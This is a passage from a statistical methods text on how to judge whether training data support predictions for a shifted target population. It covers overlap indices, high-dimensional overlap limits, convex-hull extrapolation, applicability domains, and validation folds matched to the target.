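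### Published thresholds

Tipton's *generalizability index*, introduced in 2014 for trials in education, is a Bhattacharyya coefficient. A logistic regression estimates each school's probability of being in the trial, and the index compares the distributions of these scores, on the log-odds scale, in the trial and the population. If the regression is correct, reducing the covariates to one score loses nothing, because w depends on them only through that score.

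According to Tipton, an index above 0.90 means that the sample resembles the population as closely as an equally large random sample would. Between 0.50 and 0.90 the results need reweighting, and below 0.50 researchers should not generalise. Tipton and Olsen add that the 0.90 threshold applies to about 40 schools and 20 covariates. With the same 20 covariates, it rises to 0.97 for 120 schools. With 10 covariates, it is 0.94 for 40 schools and 0.98 for 120. They advise treating 0.90 as a rule of thumb. For samples of several thousand, it is a much more lenient standard than random sampling would imply.

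The lower threshold is lenient too. For two normal distributions with equal variances, the expected effective share is the eighth power of the index. It is 43% at an index of 0.90, but only 0.4% at 0.50. By Tipton's thresholds, the target with m = 2 would need only reweighting, even though 1,000 source cases would then have an effective sample size of 18.

Lu and Chen describe an index from 0.80 to 0.90 as high generalizability, and an AUC from 0.7 to 0.8 as excellent. They took the AUC bands from a textbook scale for judging prediction models and reversed them. In their own simulation, a set of 100-patient trials with an index of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.79 overestimated the treatment effect by 28%. Whether that error is acceptable depends on the decision being made, so it can't be judged from a general label such as "excellent".

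In their simulation, both measures also depended heavily on the covariates available. For trials that overestimated the effect by 49%, the index was 0.57 and the AUC 0.90 with all seven covariates. With only three, the same trials had an index of 0.98 and an AUC of 0.55, which made them look like random samples.

Clinical researchers use a similar classifier called a *membership model*, a logistic regression that predicts which sample a patient belongs to. Its AUC (which clinicians call the c-statistic) measures how different the samples are. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues proposed it in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015) to help interpret tests of a prediction model on new patients. Good results only confirm that the prediction model is reproducible if the new patients closely resemble the original ones, but are evidence that it can be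 transported if the patients differ. Debray and colleagues give no cut-off for the AUC and warn that the membership model can overfit.

One study of a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg veins measured overlap by how well a second model could distinguish each validation sample from the original patients. This membership AUC was 0.56 for the first validation sample, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.71 and 0.68 for the other two. The diagnostic model's own AUC was 0.79 on the original patients, 0.76 in the similar sample, and 0.82 and 0.85 in the two less similar ones. It rose in those two because predicted risks varied more between patients, which made the patients easier to rank.

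In the similar sample, the odds of a clot were about 40% lower than the model predicted, although the predictors were distributed almost as before. This is conditional shift, and the membership AUC barely reflected it, even though Debray and colleagues include the outcome among the membership model's inputs. An analyst without target outcomes has to omit that input, and the AUC then measures only the difference in covariates.

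Debray and colleagues also compare the mean and standard deviation of the model's *linear predictor*, the weighted sum of covariates from which it calculates the risk. This comparison requires no target outcomes and gives the most weight to the covariates that most affect the prediction. The standard deviation was 1.45 in the similar sample and 1.47 in the original one. But two patients with very different covariates can have the same linear predictor, so similar distributions do not guarantee that the source contains patients like those in the target.

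## Why does overlap shrink as predictors are added?

Two populations can differ only slightly on each predictor and still overlap very little when all predictors are considered together. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed predictors with variance 1, and each has a mean 0.2 higher in the target than in the source. Every difference is below Rubin's limit of 0.25, and a classifier that uses only one predictor to tell the two populations apart has an AUC of at most 0.56.

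The squared shifts of independent predictors add up. With 100 predictors, each shifted by 0.2, the distance between the two means is √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. This is equivalent to one predictor with m = 2 in the running example, so the best possible AUC is 0.92 and the effective share is 1.8%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of predictors, and its last column assumes samples of equal size.

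| Predictors, each shifted by 0.2 | Equivalent m | Best possible AUC | Expected effective share | Cases with an overlap score from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 96% | 100% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.76 | 37% | 95% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 52% |
| 225 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.012% | 21% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.00001% | 7% |

This result also holds without normal distributions. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no predictors, and each is "yes" for 50% of the source and 60% of the target, which is again a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The effective share is then 2.0%.

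Correlation between the predictors can make the joint shift much smaller or larger. Suppose each pair of the 100 normal predictors has a correlation of 0.5. If all the means shift up by 0.2, the joint shift is only m = 0.28, because the predictors largely repeat one another. But if half of the means shift up by 0.2 and half shift down by 0.2, m is 2.8 and the effective share falls to 0.03%. The target then contains many combinations that are rare in the source, because predictors that usually rise together have shifted in opposite directions. A table of standardised mean differences would differ between the two cases only in the signs.

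### What strict overlap requires

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) proved a general limit on how much two populations can differ if they overlap well in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They compared treated with untreated people, but the same mathematics applies to source and target. They assumed *strict overlap*, which means that every overlap score lies between some number η and 1 − η.

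Suppose the samples are equally large and η is 0.05. The density ratio w then lies between 1/19 and 19. Since w averages 1 over the source, its variance, which is the chi-squared divergence, can be at most about 17. The inequality that limited the gap in error in the previous section applies to any average, so no quantity's mean can differ between the populations by more than √17, or about 4.1, of its standard deviations in the source.

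One such quantity is a case's position along the line from the source mean to the target mean. If the predictors are independent and have variance 1, this position also has variance 1, so the two means are at most 4.1 apart. That limit does not depend on the number of predictors, p, so the average difference per predictor is at most 4.1/√p, which is 1.3 standard deviations for 10 predictors, 0.41 for 100 and 0.13 for 1,000. The average difference need not shrink this way if the predictors are so strongly correlated that a few underlying factors account for most of their variation.

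Strict overlap is so demanding that even a single normally distributed predictor violates it if its distribution differs at all between the populations, as D'Amour and colleagues note. They consider it important because the guarantees of many flexible methods for estimating treatment effects depend on it. But weaker conditions have similar consequences. In the normal example, an effective share of at least 10% requires m to be at most about 1.5. That allows a shift of 0.15 in each of 100 independent predictors, but only 0.05 in each of 1,000.

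### More predictors make one assumption safer and the other weaker

Predictions for a new population rely on two assumptions, "same Y given X" and positivity. Adding predictors usually makes the first more plausible because it leaves fewer unmeasured differences between people with the same X. Adding education had this effect in the employment model that Cai and colleagues trained on data from West Virginia and applied to Maryland.

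Education levels also differ between the two states, so adding education reduces the overlap. In general, adding a predictor can reduce overlap or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. This is because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is a sum of nonnegative terms, one per predictor, each measuring how much that predictor helps to tell the populations apart once the earlier ones are known. In the example with 100 predictors, each contributes 0.02 to a total of 2.

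Overlap does not have to shrink if only a few variables determine who is in the source. In the sepsis tutorial, selection depended only on the time spent in hospital before intensive care. Once the classifier has that time, other measurements don't help it tell the samples apart. D'Amour and colleagues describe such cases as a way to have both many predictors and good overlap. However, researchers rarely control selection so completely, and they need to justify separately any assumption that few variables determine it.

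A researcher can also restrict predictions to cases with acceptable overlap scores, but with many predictors this may exclude most cases. In the table above, 52% of cases have a score from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 predictors, but only 7% do with 400. D'Amour and colleagues prove that this share cannot exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by the lower cut-off. With 400 predictors, the error rate is 0.023 and the lower cut-off is 0.1, so the limit is 23%.

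### Does leaving the convex hull mean extrapolating?

The definition of extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training cases also becomes less useful in high dimensions. With one predictor, the hull is the range of the data, but with many predictors, nearly every new case lies outside the hull, even if it comes from the same population as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed this out before Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) made it the subject of a debate in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*.

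Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N cases drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. In their version, as d grows, a new case almost certainly lies outside the hull if N is below

2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly inside if N is above it. This threshold is 51 for d = 20, about 670,000 for d = 50 and about 11 trillion for d = 100.

These numbers are far too low for a new case to fall inside the hull. For each training case, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to that case. Together the smaller balls cover the hull, and each has at most 1/2^d of the large ball's volume. The chance that a new case lies inside the hull is therefore at most N/2^d. An even chance requires at least 520,000 cases for d = 20, 560 trillion for d = 50 and 6 × 10²⁹ for d = 100. The lower numbers instead give roughly how large a sample can be before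 any of its own cases falls inside the hull of the others. The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' main point that the hull of any realistic sample misses almost all new cases in high dimensions.

They also tested real images, using ResNet18, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, to describe each image by 512 features. They then selected 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images. There were 50,000 training images for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs), and about a million for ImageNet.

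| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify images outside the convex hull of the training data very accurately, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will perform. They are right, because a criterion that puts nearly every case in the same category cannot separate good predictions from bad ones. But their training and test images came from the same collections, so there was no deliberate covariate shift, and they did not examine whether errors increase where training images are sparse. Their results therefore leave open whether predictions become less accurate outside the support of the training distribution.

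A new case can be outside the hull of the training data but within their support, or inside the hull but outside the support. Suppose 1,000 training cases are evenly spaced on a circle. A new case on the circle midway between two neighbours is outside the hull, although both neighbours are about 0.3% of the radius away. The centre of the circle is inside the hull but far from every training case. Similarly, if a dataset contains only people in their twenties and seventies, 50-year-olds are inside its hull but outside its support.

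Later studies found that closeness to the training data is more informative than whether a point lies inside the data's convex hull. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) examined the last hidden layer of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A second network compressed the layer's 128 values to between 2 and 16. Four or eight were enough to preserve classification accuracy, and with so few dimensions almost all test images lay inside the hull. This result depends on the compression, however, and Balestriero and colleagues had shown that common dimension-reduction methods can make points appear to be inside the hull when none of them are.

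Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding does not have this weakness because, with 16 dimensions, about half of the test images were inside the hull, which allowed the two criteria to be compared. Distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification much better than hull membership did. Distance was also informative in the original layer, without compression, except for some distance measures for one type of network that performed poorly on CIFAR-10.

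In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) found the same for models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. The models needed 10 to 20 dimensions to reach their best accuracy, and with that many, almost no test cases were inside the hull. Errors in the predicted forces were larger where training cases were sparser. This relation varied between materials and models, and it is probably looser for single predictions because the researchers averaged errors over cases with similar density.

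Some researchers still use the hull in modified form. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), which deals with optimisation problems that contain a fitted model, suggests that the plain hull may be too conservative and discusses an enlarged one. Enlarging the hull admits more cases just outside the original, but the hull still contains any gaps in the training data.

### Overlap matters only where the outcome depends on it

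A weakness of distance and density measures is that they count every predictor, whether or not it affects the outcome. Suppose that financial literacy depended only on mathematics scores, and that these had the same distribution in Flanders and Wallonia. If we add the test language as a predictor, which is Dutch for every Flemish student and French for every Walloon student, the AUC becomes 1, the overlap coefficient 0 and the chi-squared divergence infinite. Yet a model that uses only mathematics scores would still be equally accurate in both regions.

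Bruns-Smith, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Overlap for Learning Under Distribution Shift*, propose "tailored" divergences to deal with such cases. One way to write the ordinary chi-squared divergence is as the largest value, over all functions f of the predictors, of

(target mean of f − source mean of f)² / source variance of f

The divergence is infinite in the example because f can be the language of the test, which differs between the regions but is constant within the source. A tailored divergence considers only functions that could plausibly describe the outcome. If those functions depend only on mathematics scores, the divergence is zero.

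A tailored divergence D also gives a tailored effective share, 1/(1 + D). This share applies when we use source outcomes to estimate the average outcome in the target, if the true relation belongs to the chosen class and the noise is equally large everywhere. The table shows the share for the running example with one predictor.

| Relations allowed | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 50% | 20% | 10% |
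| Up to quadratic | 40% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Up to cubic | 38% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Any relation | 37% | 1.8% | 0.012% |

When m = 2, a source sample of 1,000 is thus worth about 200 target cases if the relation is a straight line, but only 18 if it could have any form. The figure of 200 depends on the straight-line assumption. If the true relation is Y = X², the straight-line estimate of the target's average outcome is 1, while the true average is 5.

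Even when the class of functions is known, more complex relations can't be extrapolated as far from the data. *Optimal Extrapolation Bounds for Sparse Fourier Sums* (2026) studies signals that are sums of at most k waves, observed between −1 and 1. The worst-case error of a fitted model grows only as a power of k very close to that interval, but exponentially with k at a fixed distance from it.

*Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (Bruns-Smith and Feller, 2022) shows that an assumption about the outcome can replace positivity. In its example, the source is uniform between 1 and 2, and the target is uniform between 1.01 and 2.01. One per cent of the target lies outside the source's support, so the density ratio does not exist there. But if the expected outcome always lies between −B and B, suitable weights can give an estimate of the target's average outcome with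 a bias of at most 0.02B.

How much to extrapolate therefore depends on how much one trusts the assumed form of the relation. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) includes simulations with ten training cases and a target case outside their hull. When the true relation was linear, unrestricted linear extrapolation gave the smallest error. When the relation was nonlinear, a little extrapolation could reduce the error, but too much increased it.

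### Which predictors to keep

Including an irrelevant predictor can reduce accuracy. Suppose that Y is a straight-line function of X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and that X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both populations. An irrelevant predictor, X₂, also has variance 1, but its mean is 0 in the source and 10 in the target. A regression on X₁ alone, fitted to n source cases, has an expected excess error of about 2/n in the target. Including X₂ raises this to about 103/n, because any error in its estimated coefficient is multiplied by the value of X₂, which averages 10 in the target. With 100 source cases, the excess error is about 0.02 without X₂ and about 1 with it.

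*Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for treatment effects: replacing the predictors with any summary of them never reduces overlap. The less the summary reveals about which group a case belongs to, the better the overlap, but the summary must retain the information needed to avoid bias. A variable that predicts group membership but not the outcome should therefore be left out.

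One such summary is the *prognostic score*, a function of the predictors that contains all their information about the outcome. In the example with 100 independent predictors, suppose the outcome depends on a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size. If all the weights are positive, the score also shifts by 2 standard deviations, and summarising the predictors does not improve overlap. If half of the weights are positive and half negative, the shifts cancel and the score has the same distribution in both populations. If only four predictors have non-zero weights, and these are equal and positive, the score shifts by 0.4 standard deviations and the effective share is 85%.

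Clivio and colleagues found that prognostic scores gave the best overlap among the linear summaries they analysed for normally distributed predictors. In their experiments, the scores also improved treatment-effect estimates more often than the other summaries did. But analysts must estimate the score from outcomes in the source, and if they assume the wrong form for it, they can lose information that matters in the target.

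Even relevant predictors do not all need the same overlap. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues study outcomes that are the sum of two functions, each with its own predictors. They show that a fitted model is more robust to shifts in the predictors of the simpler function. For example, if an outcome rises linearly with age but depends on income in a complicated way, a shift in age should increase prediction error less than an equally large shift in income.

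An analyst cannot always tell from the source data which predictors are irrelevant. If every Flemish student took the test in Dutch, the Flemish scores contain no information about the effect of taking it in French. To justify leaving out test language as a predictor, the analyst needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a study in which similar students took the test in both languages.

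## Which individual predictions lack support in the training data?

Measures such as the AUC and the effective sample size describe whole samples, but someone acting on a prediction needs to know whether the training data support that particular case. Some target cases have many close counterparts in the source even when the two populations overlap poorly, and a few may have none even when the overlap is good. Several checks can find these unsupported cases from their covariates alone.

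### Ranges, averages and distances

The simplest check is whether each covariate of the new case falls between the smallest and largest values in the training data. Ecologists use a graded version called the *multivariate environmental similarity surface*, or MESS, which Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010) introduced in *The art of modelling range-shifting species* for models that use climate to predict where a species can live. For each covariate, let f be the percentage of training cases with a lower value than the new case. Within the training range, the score is 2f if f is at most 50 and 2(100 − f) if it is higher, so it is 100 at the median and falls towards 0 at either end. Outside the range, the score is minus the distance to the nearest end, as a percentage of the range's width. The MESS value is the lowest score across all covariates.

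In the running example, 1,000 source cases at evenly spaced percentiles range from −3.29 to 3.29. The score is 100 at x = 0, about 5 at x = 2 and −11 at x = 4. Such checks matter in practice. Qiao and colleagues (2018) tested 11 algorithms on regions of Eurasia held out from training, and the models did worse the less the environments there resembled those in the training regions.

MESS assesses each covariate separately, so it misses new combinations of familiar values. Suppose two normally distributed covariates have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A case at (1.5, −1.5) is extremely rare and one at (1.5, 1.5) is ordinary, but both have a MESS value of 13. Elith and colleagues therefore also compared present and future correlations between pairs of predictors, according to Methods Blog's *10th Anniversary Volume 1* (2020).

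The *Mahalanobis distance* takes correlations into account. If x̄ is the mean of the training cases and S their covariance matrix, the distance of a new case x is

D = √((x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄))

The Mahalanobis distance, D, is 1.5 for the ordinary case and 6.7 for the rare one. In a linear regression with an intercept, a case's leverage equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), so leverage and Mahalanobis distance rank cases in the same order. A common rule in chemistry flags cases with more than three times the average leverage. In the running example, this rule flags cases more than 2.24 from the source mean, which make up 41% of the target for m = 2.

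Both MESS and the Mahalanobis distance can miss gaps in the middle of the data. If the earlier dataset, with only people in their twenties and seventies, has equally many of each, a 50-year-old gets the best possible MESS value, 100, because half of the training cases are younger. The Mahalanobis distance is also near its minimum of 0, even though the data include nobody close to that age.

The distance to the nearest training case reveals such gaps, but a single isolated training case, or one with a recording error, can make a whole neighbourhood look covered. Using several neighbours reduces this problem. For example, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks locations by their average distance to the five nearest training cases. An alternative is to count the training cases within a fixed distance. The table compares what the checks detect.

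| Check | Value outside the range | New combination of familiar values | Gap in the middle | Only one training case nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check or MESS | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mahalanobis distance or leverage | Usually | If it breaks a linear correlation | No | No |
| Distance to nearest training case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of training cases nearby | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

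The last two checks depend heavily on how the analyst measures distance. If income is in euros and age in years, income will dominate the distance. Dividing each covariate by its standard deviation solves this but gives irrelevant covariates as much influence as relevant ones.

Chemists have faced these choices for decades with models that predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. They call the set of molecules for which a model is reliable its *applicability domain*. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) cites chemical methods that define this domain by convex hulls, distances to one or several neighbours, or local density. One method measures distance between a neural network's internal features, which reflect what the network has learned is relevant to the prediction, but it works only for neural networks.

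### Rules that people can read

A case's distance from the training data shows that it is unusual but not which kinds of people the data cover. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues developed OverRule (*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, 2020), an algorithm that describes the covered region in short rules, like the eligibility criteria of a clinical trial. They mainly compared treated with untreated people, but the method can also compare training and target samples.

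OverRule requires a case to lie in the region that holds nearly all the pooled data, and each group's estimated probability there must exceed a minimum, such as 0.1. The second condition is not enough on its own, because a classifier can estimate a middling probability in a place where neither group has any cases. Oberst and colleagues illustrate this with measurements of two iris species. An earlier method, MaxBox, searches for the largest box in which all the observed cases have acceptable estimated probabilities. Its box also contained several flowers of a third species that was absent from the data.

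The algorithm first finds the region that holds the data. It scatters artificial points evenly over the space of possible covariate values, then searches for rules that cover a chosen share of the real cases, such as 98%, and as few artificial points as possible. Next, an ordinary classifier estimates the group probabilities, and a second set of rules approximates the region where those probabilities are high enough. A penalty on the number of rules and conditions keeps the description short.

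Oberst and colleagues tested OverRule on data from a US job training trial and from people outside the trial. They treated the trial participants as the true region of overlap. OverRule's rules had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy inside and outside the region) of 0.88. The logistic regression that the rules approximated had 0.96, and MaxBox had 0.80. One rule excluded people who had more than 11 years of education but no degree and had earned over $33,000 in 1974. Another included unmarried people who had earned at most $10,000 in 1975.

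Readable rules also let experts notice unexpected patterns. In a study of opioid prescriptions after surgery, the rules separated heart patients by whether they had had urinary surgery. Hospitals bill catheters as urinary procedures, which partly explained the split. Two surgeons and a medical student found these rules easy to interpret but struggled with rules that described who was excluded. The rules had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 against the classifier's labels, so they would reproduce any mistakes the classifier made about the overlap.

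### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma's method combines distance with a measure of relevance. They developed it for environmental maps, which often extend far beyond the places where anyone has taken measurements. A global map of soil nematodes, for example, includes predictions for central Africa, although the training data contained no samples from there. The *area of applicability* is the set of new cases close enough to the training data for the cross-validated error to hold on average. An analyst finds it in five steps:

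1. Scale each predictor by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply each scaled predictor by its importance in the fitted model. For a random forest, this is the increase in squared error when the predictor's values are randomly shuffled.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance from the new case to the nearest training case in this weighted space.
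4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the *dissimilarity index*.
5. Calculate the same index for every training case, using only training cases from other cross-validation folds as possible neighbours. The largest of these values, after removing outliers, is the threshold. New cases with a higher index are outside the area.

In Meyer and Pebesma's worked example, the new case is 2.46 from the nearest training case, and the average distance between training cases is 2.29. The index is therefore 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07, so the new case is further from every training case than training cases are from each other on average. In their main case study, the threshold was only 0.64.

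The fifth step uses the folds because cross-validation tests the model only at the distances between held-out cases and the remaining folds. Its error estimate is evidence about new cases at similar distances from the training data, but little evidence about cases further away.

In the first version of the paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used a different threshold, which they chose by simulation. They constructed 81 artificial outcomes across Europe from climate data. For each outcome, they drew three random samples each of 25, 50, 75 and 100 locations, which gave 972 prediction tasks. They trained a random forest for each task and compared six possible thresholds. With the 0.95 quantile of the training cases' indices as the threshold, the cross-validated error differed from the true error inside the area by 0.002 on average, for outcomes that ranged from about 0 to 1. They recommended this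 quantile with reservations because all the simulations had a similar design.

The 2021 version replaced the quantile with the outlier-removed maximum, which is the largest index no more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile. In the case study, this raised the threshold from 0.59 to 0.64. The typical error (root mean squared error, RMSE) was 0.07 inside the new area and 0.44 outside it, compared with a cross-validated estimate of 0.08. The current software manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* by Meyer, Milà and colleagues, keeps this threshold. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests* (2026) uses it for a map of the Carpathians.

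The index is better at separating two groups of cases than at predicting the error of each case. In the case study, its correlation with the true absolute error was 0.71, or 0.62 without importance weights. But when Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate errors within the area across all 972 tasks, the average R² was only 0.21. Results on real data are similar. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) estimates trade at ports from satellite images and repeatedly tests the index on held-out ports in the United States. The index's rank correlation with the error averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56 of 60 tests.

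An average error can hide differences between individual predictions, as in the running example. Suppose again that Y = X² and the model predicts 1 for every X, with a cross-validated error of 2. The table assumes a large random source sample and ten random folds. With one predictor, the importance weight cancels out.

| Target mean m | Share of target inside the area | Mean squared error inside | Mean squared error outside |
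|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 1.0 | 14 |
| 1 | 82% | 2.0 | 29 |
| 2 | 52% | 5.6 | 65 |
| 3 | 21% | 13.6 | 147 |

The threshold removes the worst errors in every row, but for m = 2 the error inside the area is still nearly three times the cross-validated estimate. This happens because the threshold limits how far a case may be from the training data but not how many cases may be close to that limit. As m increases, more of the cases inside the area are near its edge, where the line fits badly.

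The shares in the table also hardly depend on the sample size. With 1,000 source cases, a new case counts as inside if it is within about 0.007 of a training case. With 10,000 source cases, the training cases are closer together, so the limit falls to 0.0007, and about as many target cases exceed it as before. Random folds therefore define an area where training cases are dense relative to the rest of the sample, but there may still be too few of them for an accurate prediction.

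### Counting similar training cases

*Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, December 2025) addresses the problem of isolated neighbours. It keeps the same weighted distances and threshold but counts the training cases within the threshold. This count, called the *local point density*, is zero for every case outside the area of applicability. Inside the area, it distinguishes a case with one similar training case from a case with thirty.

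They tested it on an artificial outcome for Europe, similar to those of Meyer and Pebesma, with 100 training locations. The locations were random in one design and formed ten clusters of ten in the other. A random forest predicted the outcome for about 82,000 places where the true value was known.

| | Random locations | Clustered locations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated RMSE | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| True RMSE, whole map | 0.10 | 0.11 |
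| True RMSE inside the area | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| Share of the map inside the area | 90% | 96% |
| R² of error estimates from the dissimilarity index | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| R² of error estimates from the local point density | 0.74 | 0.71 |

For the random locations, cross-validation underestimated the error of the whole map by half, but its estimate was about right inside the area. The excluded tenth of the map must have had an RMSE of about 0.3. For the clustered locations, the cross-validation estimate matched the error of the whole map but overestimated the error inside the area.

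The R² values measure how well each method estimated the RMSE of groups of places with similar indices or counts, not how well it predicted the error at a single place, which is harder. The study also drew only one sample for each design. In some parts of the clustered map, error estimates based on the count were far too high.

Schumacher and colleagues then mapped plant species richness in South America from 703 survey locations. In the western Amazon, the dissimilarity index was low, but the predictions relied on only a few similar survey locations. They would have looked well supported if judged by the index alone, without the count of similar locations.

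The count depends on the threshold, so analysts can use it to compare cases within one dataset but not across studies. In the running example with random folds, the expected count is 5.7 at x = 0 and 0.8 at x = 2, whether the source has 1,000 cases or 100,000.

### What the area depends on

The choice of folds can change the area of applicability considerably. Meyer and Pebesma showed this with 500 training locations in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, nearly every held-out location had a close neighbour in another fold, so the cross-validated RMSE was only 0.019 and the area was small. When they held out whole clusters, the estimated RMSE rose to 0.036 and the area became much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, respectively. An area of applicability therefore means little without its error estimate and the folds used.

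Different ways of calculating the importance scores also produce different areas, as do different scales for a predictor. Replacing income with its logarithm, for example, does not affect how a random forest fits the data, but it changes the distances between cases.

A more serious problem is that both the scaling and the importance scores come from the source. Every Flemish student took the test in Dutch, so the test language has a standard deviation of zero in the source and cannot be scaled. An analyst would have to leave the language out, and Walloon students could then fall inside the area even if taking the test in French affected their scores.

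The simulations are also a favourable test because the artificial outcomes were smooth functions of climate variables that the model could use. Most large errors therefore came from gaps in the training data. Both research teams expect a weaker link between distance and error when the predictors explain the outcome less well.

No check that uses only covariates can detect conditional shift. *Watching Trade from Space* applies its model to 35 Russian ports, none of which is more dissimilar from the training data than the most dissimilar port in the United States. This is reassuring about the predictors, but the same satellite measurements could still correspond to different amounts of trade in the two countries. Meyer and Pebesma therefore call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

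### Matching validation folds to the target

Since the folds determine both the error estimate and the area, an analyst should choose them with the target in mind. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the evaluation method.

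Random folds test the model on cases close to the training data, which makes the estimate too optimistic if the target is further away. Many researchers instead hold out whole geographic blocks, but this makes the estimate too pessimistic if training locations are spread evenly over the target area. *Distance-matched cross-validation* looks for folds between these extremes. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, describe how it works:

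1. Calculate the distance from each target case to its nearest training case.
2. Group the training cases into clusters, and merge the clusters into the desired number of folds. Repeat this with different numbers of clusters.
3. For each candidate set of folds, calculate the distance from every training case to its nearest neighbour in another fold.
4. Choose the set whose distances are distributed most like those in the first step, as measured by the area between the two cumulative curves.

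For the South American species data, the RMSE was 24.16 species with random folds and 33.34 with matched folds. Both used the same model and predictors, so the difference comes from how far the held-out locations were from the training locations. Nobody knows the true error for the whole continent, so the evidence for matched folds comes mainly from simulations.

Linnenbrink and colleagues ran such a simulation for forest biomass in the Amazon basin, with 100 repetitions of four sampling designs. Random folds estimated the error well when the training locations were random, but underestimated it for the other designs. Matched folds gave reliable estimates for random, biased and clustered samples, but underestimated the error when the target was a new region. The folds could match the distances on the map, but the new region had predictor values that no fold contained. Restricting the comparison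 to the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true error.

These examples match geographic distances, but the same idea works with distances between covariates. For the Belgian data, an analyst could hold out groups of Flemish students who are about as far from the other Flemish students as the Walloon students are, but only up to the largest distances within the Flemish sample. An unbiased estimate for all Walloon students would require financial literacy scores from a random sample of them.

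### Withholding, flagging or collecting data

Meyer and Pebesma recommend showing predictions only inside the area of applicability. Mapmakers already do something similar when they leave Antarctica blank, but high mountains may differ just as much from the training data if a model was trained in lowlands. Withholding a prediction makes sense when a wrong value would do more harm than a missing one. For example, many other models use global soil maps as inputs, so errors in the maps would carry over into those models.

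Withholding predictions also changes the population that the results describe. In the running example with Y = X² and m = 2, the average outcome is 5 for the whole target but 2.3 for the cases inside the area, so even perfect predictions for those cases would give a misleading average for the target. In Belgium, the students without predictions would probably include many with low mathematics scores and little family wealth, who may be the students a school authority most wants to know about.

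If someone has to make a decision anyway, as a doctor does with an unusual patient, a flagged prediction may be more useful than none. The flag can include the number of similar training cases, the covariates that make the case unusual, and an expected error estimated from the relation between dissimilarity and error in cross-validation. Meyer and Pebesma extended this relation from a dissimilarity index of 0.50 to 0.79 in their clustered example by repeating cross-validation with increasingly distinct folds. For cases beyond the last tested value, the flag should indicate that no error estimate is available.

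Of the three options, only collecting outcomes adds information about the unsupported cases. It is most worthwhile when there are many such cases and the outcome is affordable to measure. The dissimilarity index requires no outcomes from new cases, so an analyst can compare possible additions to the training data before measuring their outcomes. In Belgium, good candidates would be Walloon students who differ greatly from every Flemish student but resemble many other Walloon students. Also testing some Walloon students who have Flemish counterparts would show whether students with the same covariates have similar scores in both regions.

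## Can prediction intervals and shift alarms reveal failure without target outcomes?

Many models output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, usually derived from the same source cases and assumptions as the prediction itself. Where those assumptions fail, both can be wrong, so it is still useful to check how far a new case is from the training data.

### When a model's own uncertainty misleads

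The spread of a random forest's trees, which analysts often use as a measure of uncertainty, is constant beyond the training data because each tree's prediction is constant there. The earlier example had Y = X², noise of variance 1 and 100 training cases between −3 and 3. If the outermost leaves hold about five cases each, the trees' predictions have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 at both x = 5 and x = 50, while the forest's error grows from about 17 to about 2,500.

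The spread of the trees' predictions can also be a poor guide to error within a realistic map. In Meyer and Pebesma's simulated map of Europe, the standard deviation of those predictions had a very different geographic pattern from the true errors, while the dissimilarity index followed the errors much better. They conclude that the spread shows where a forest is sensitive to changes in its training data, but not where it lacks data.

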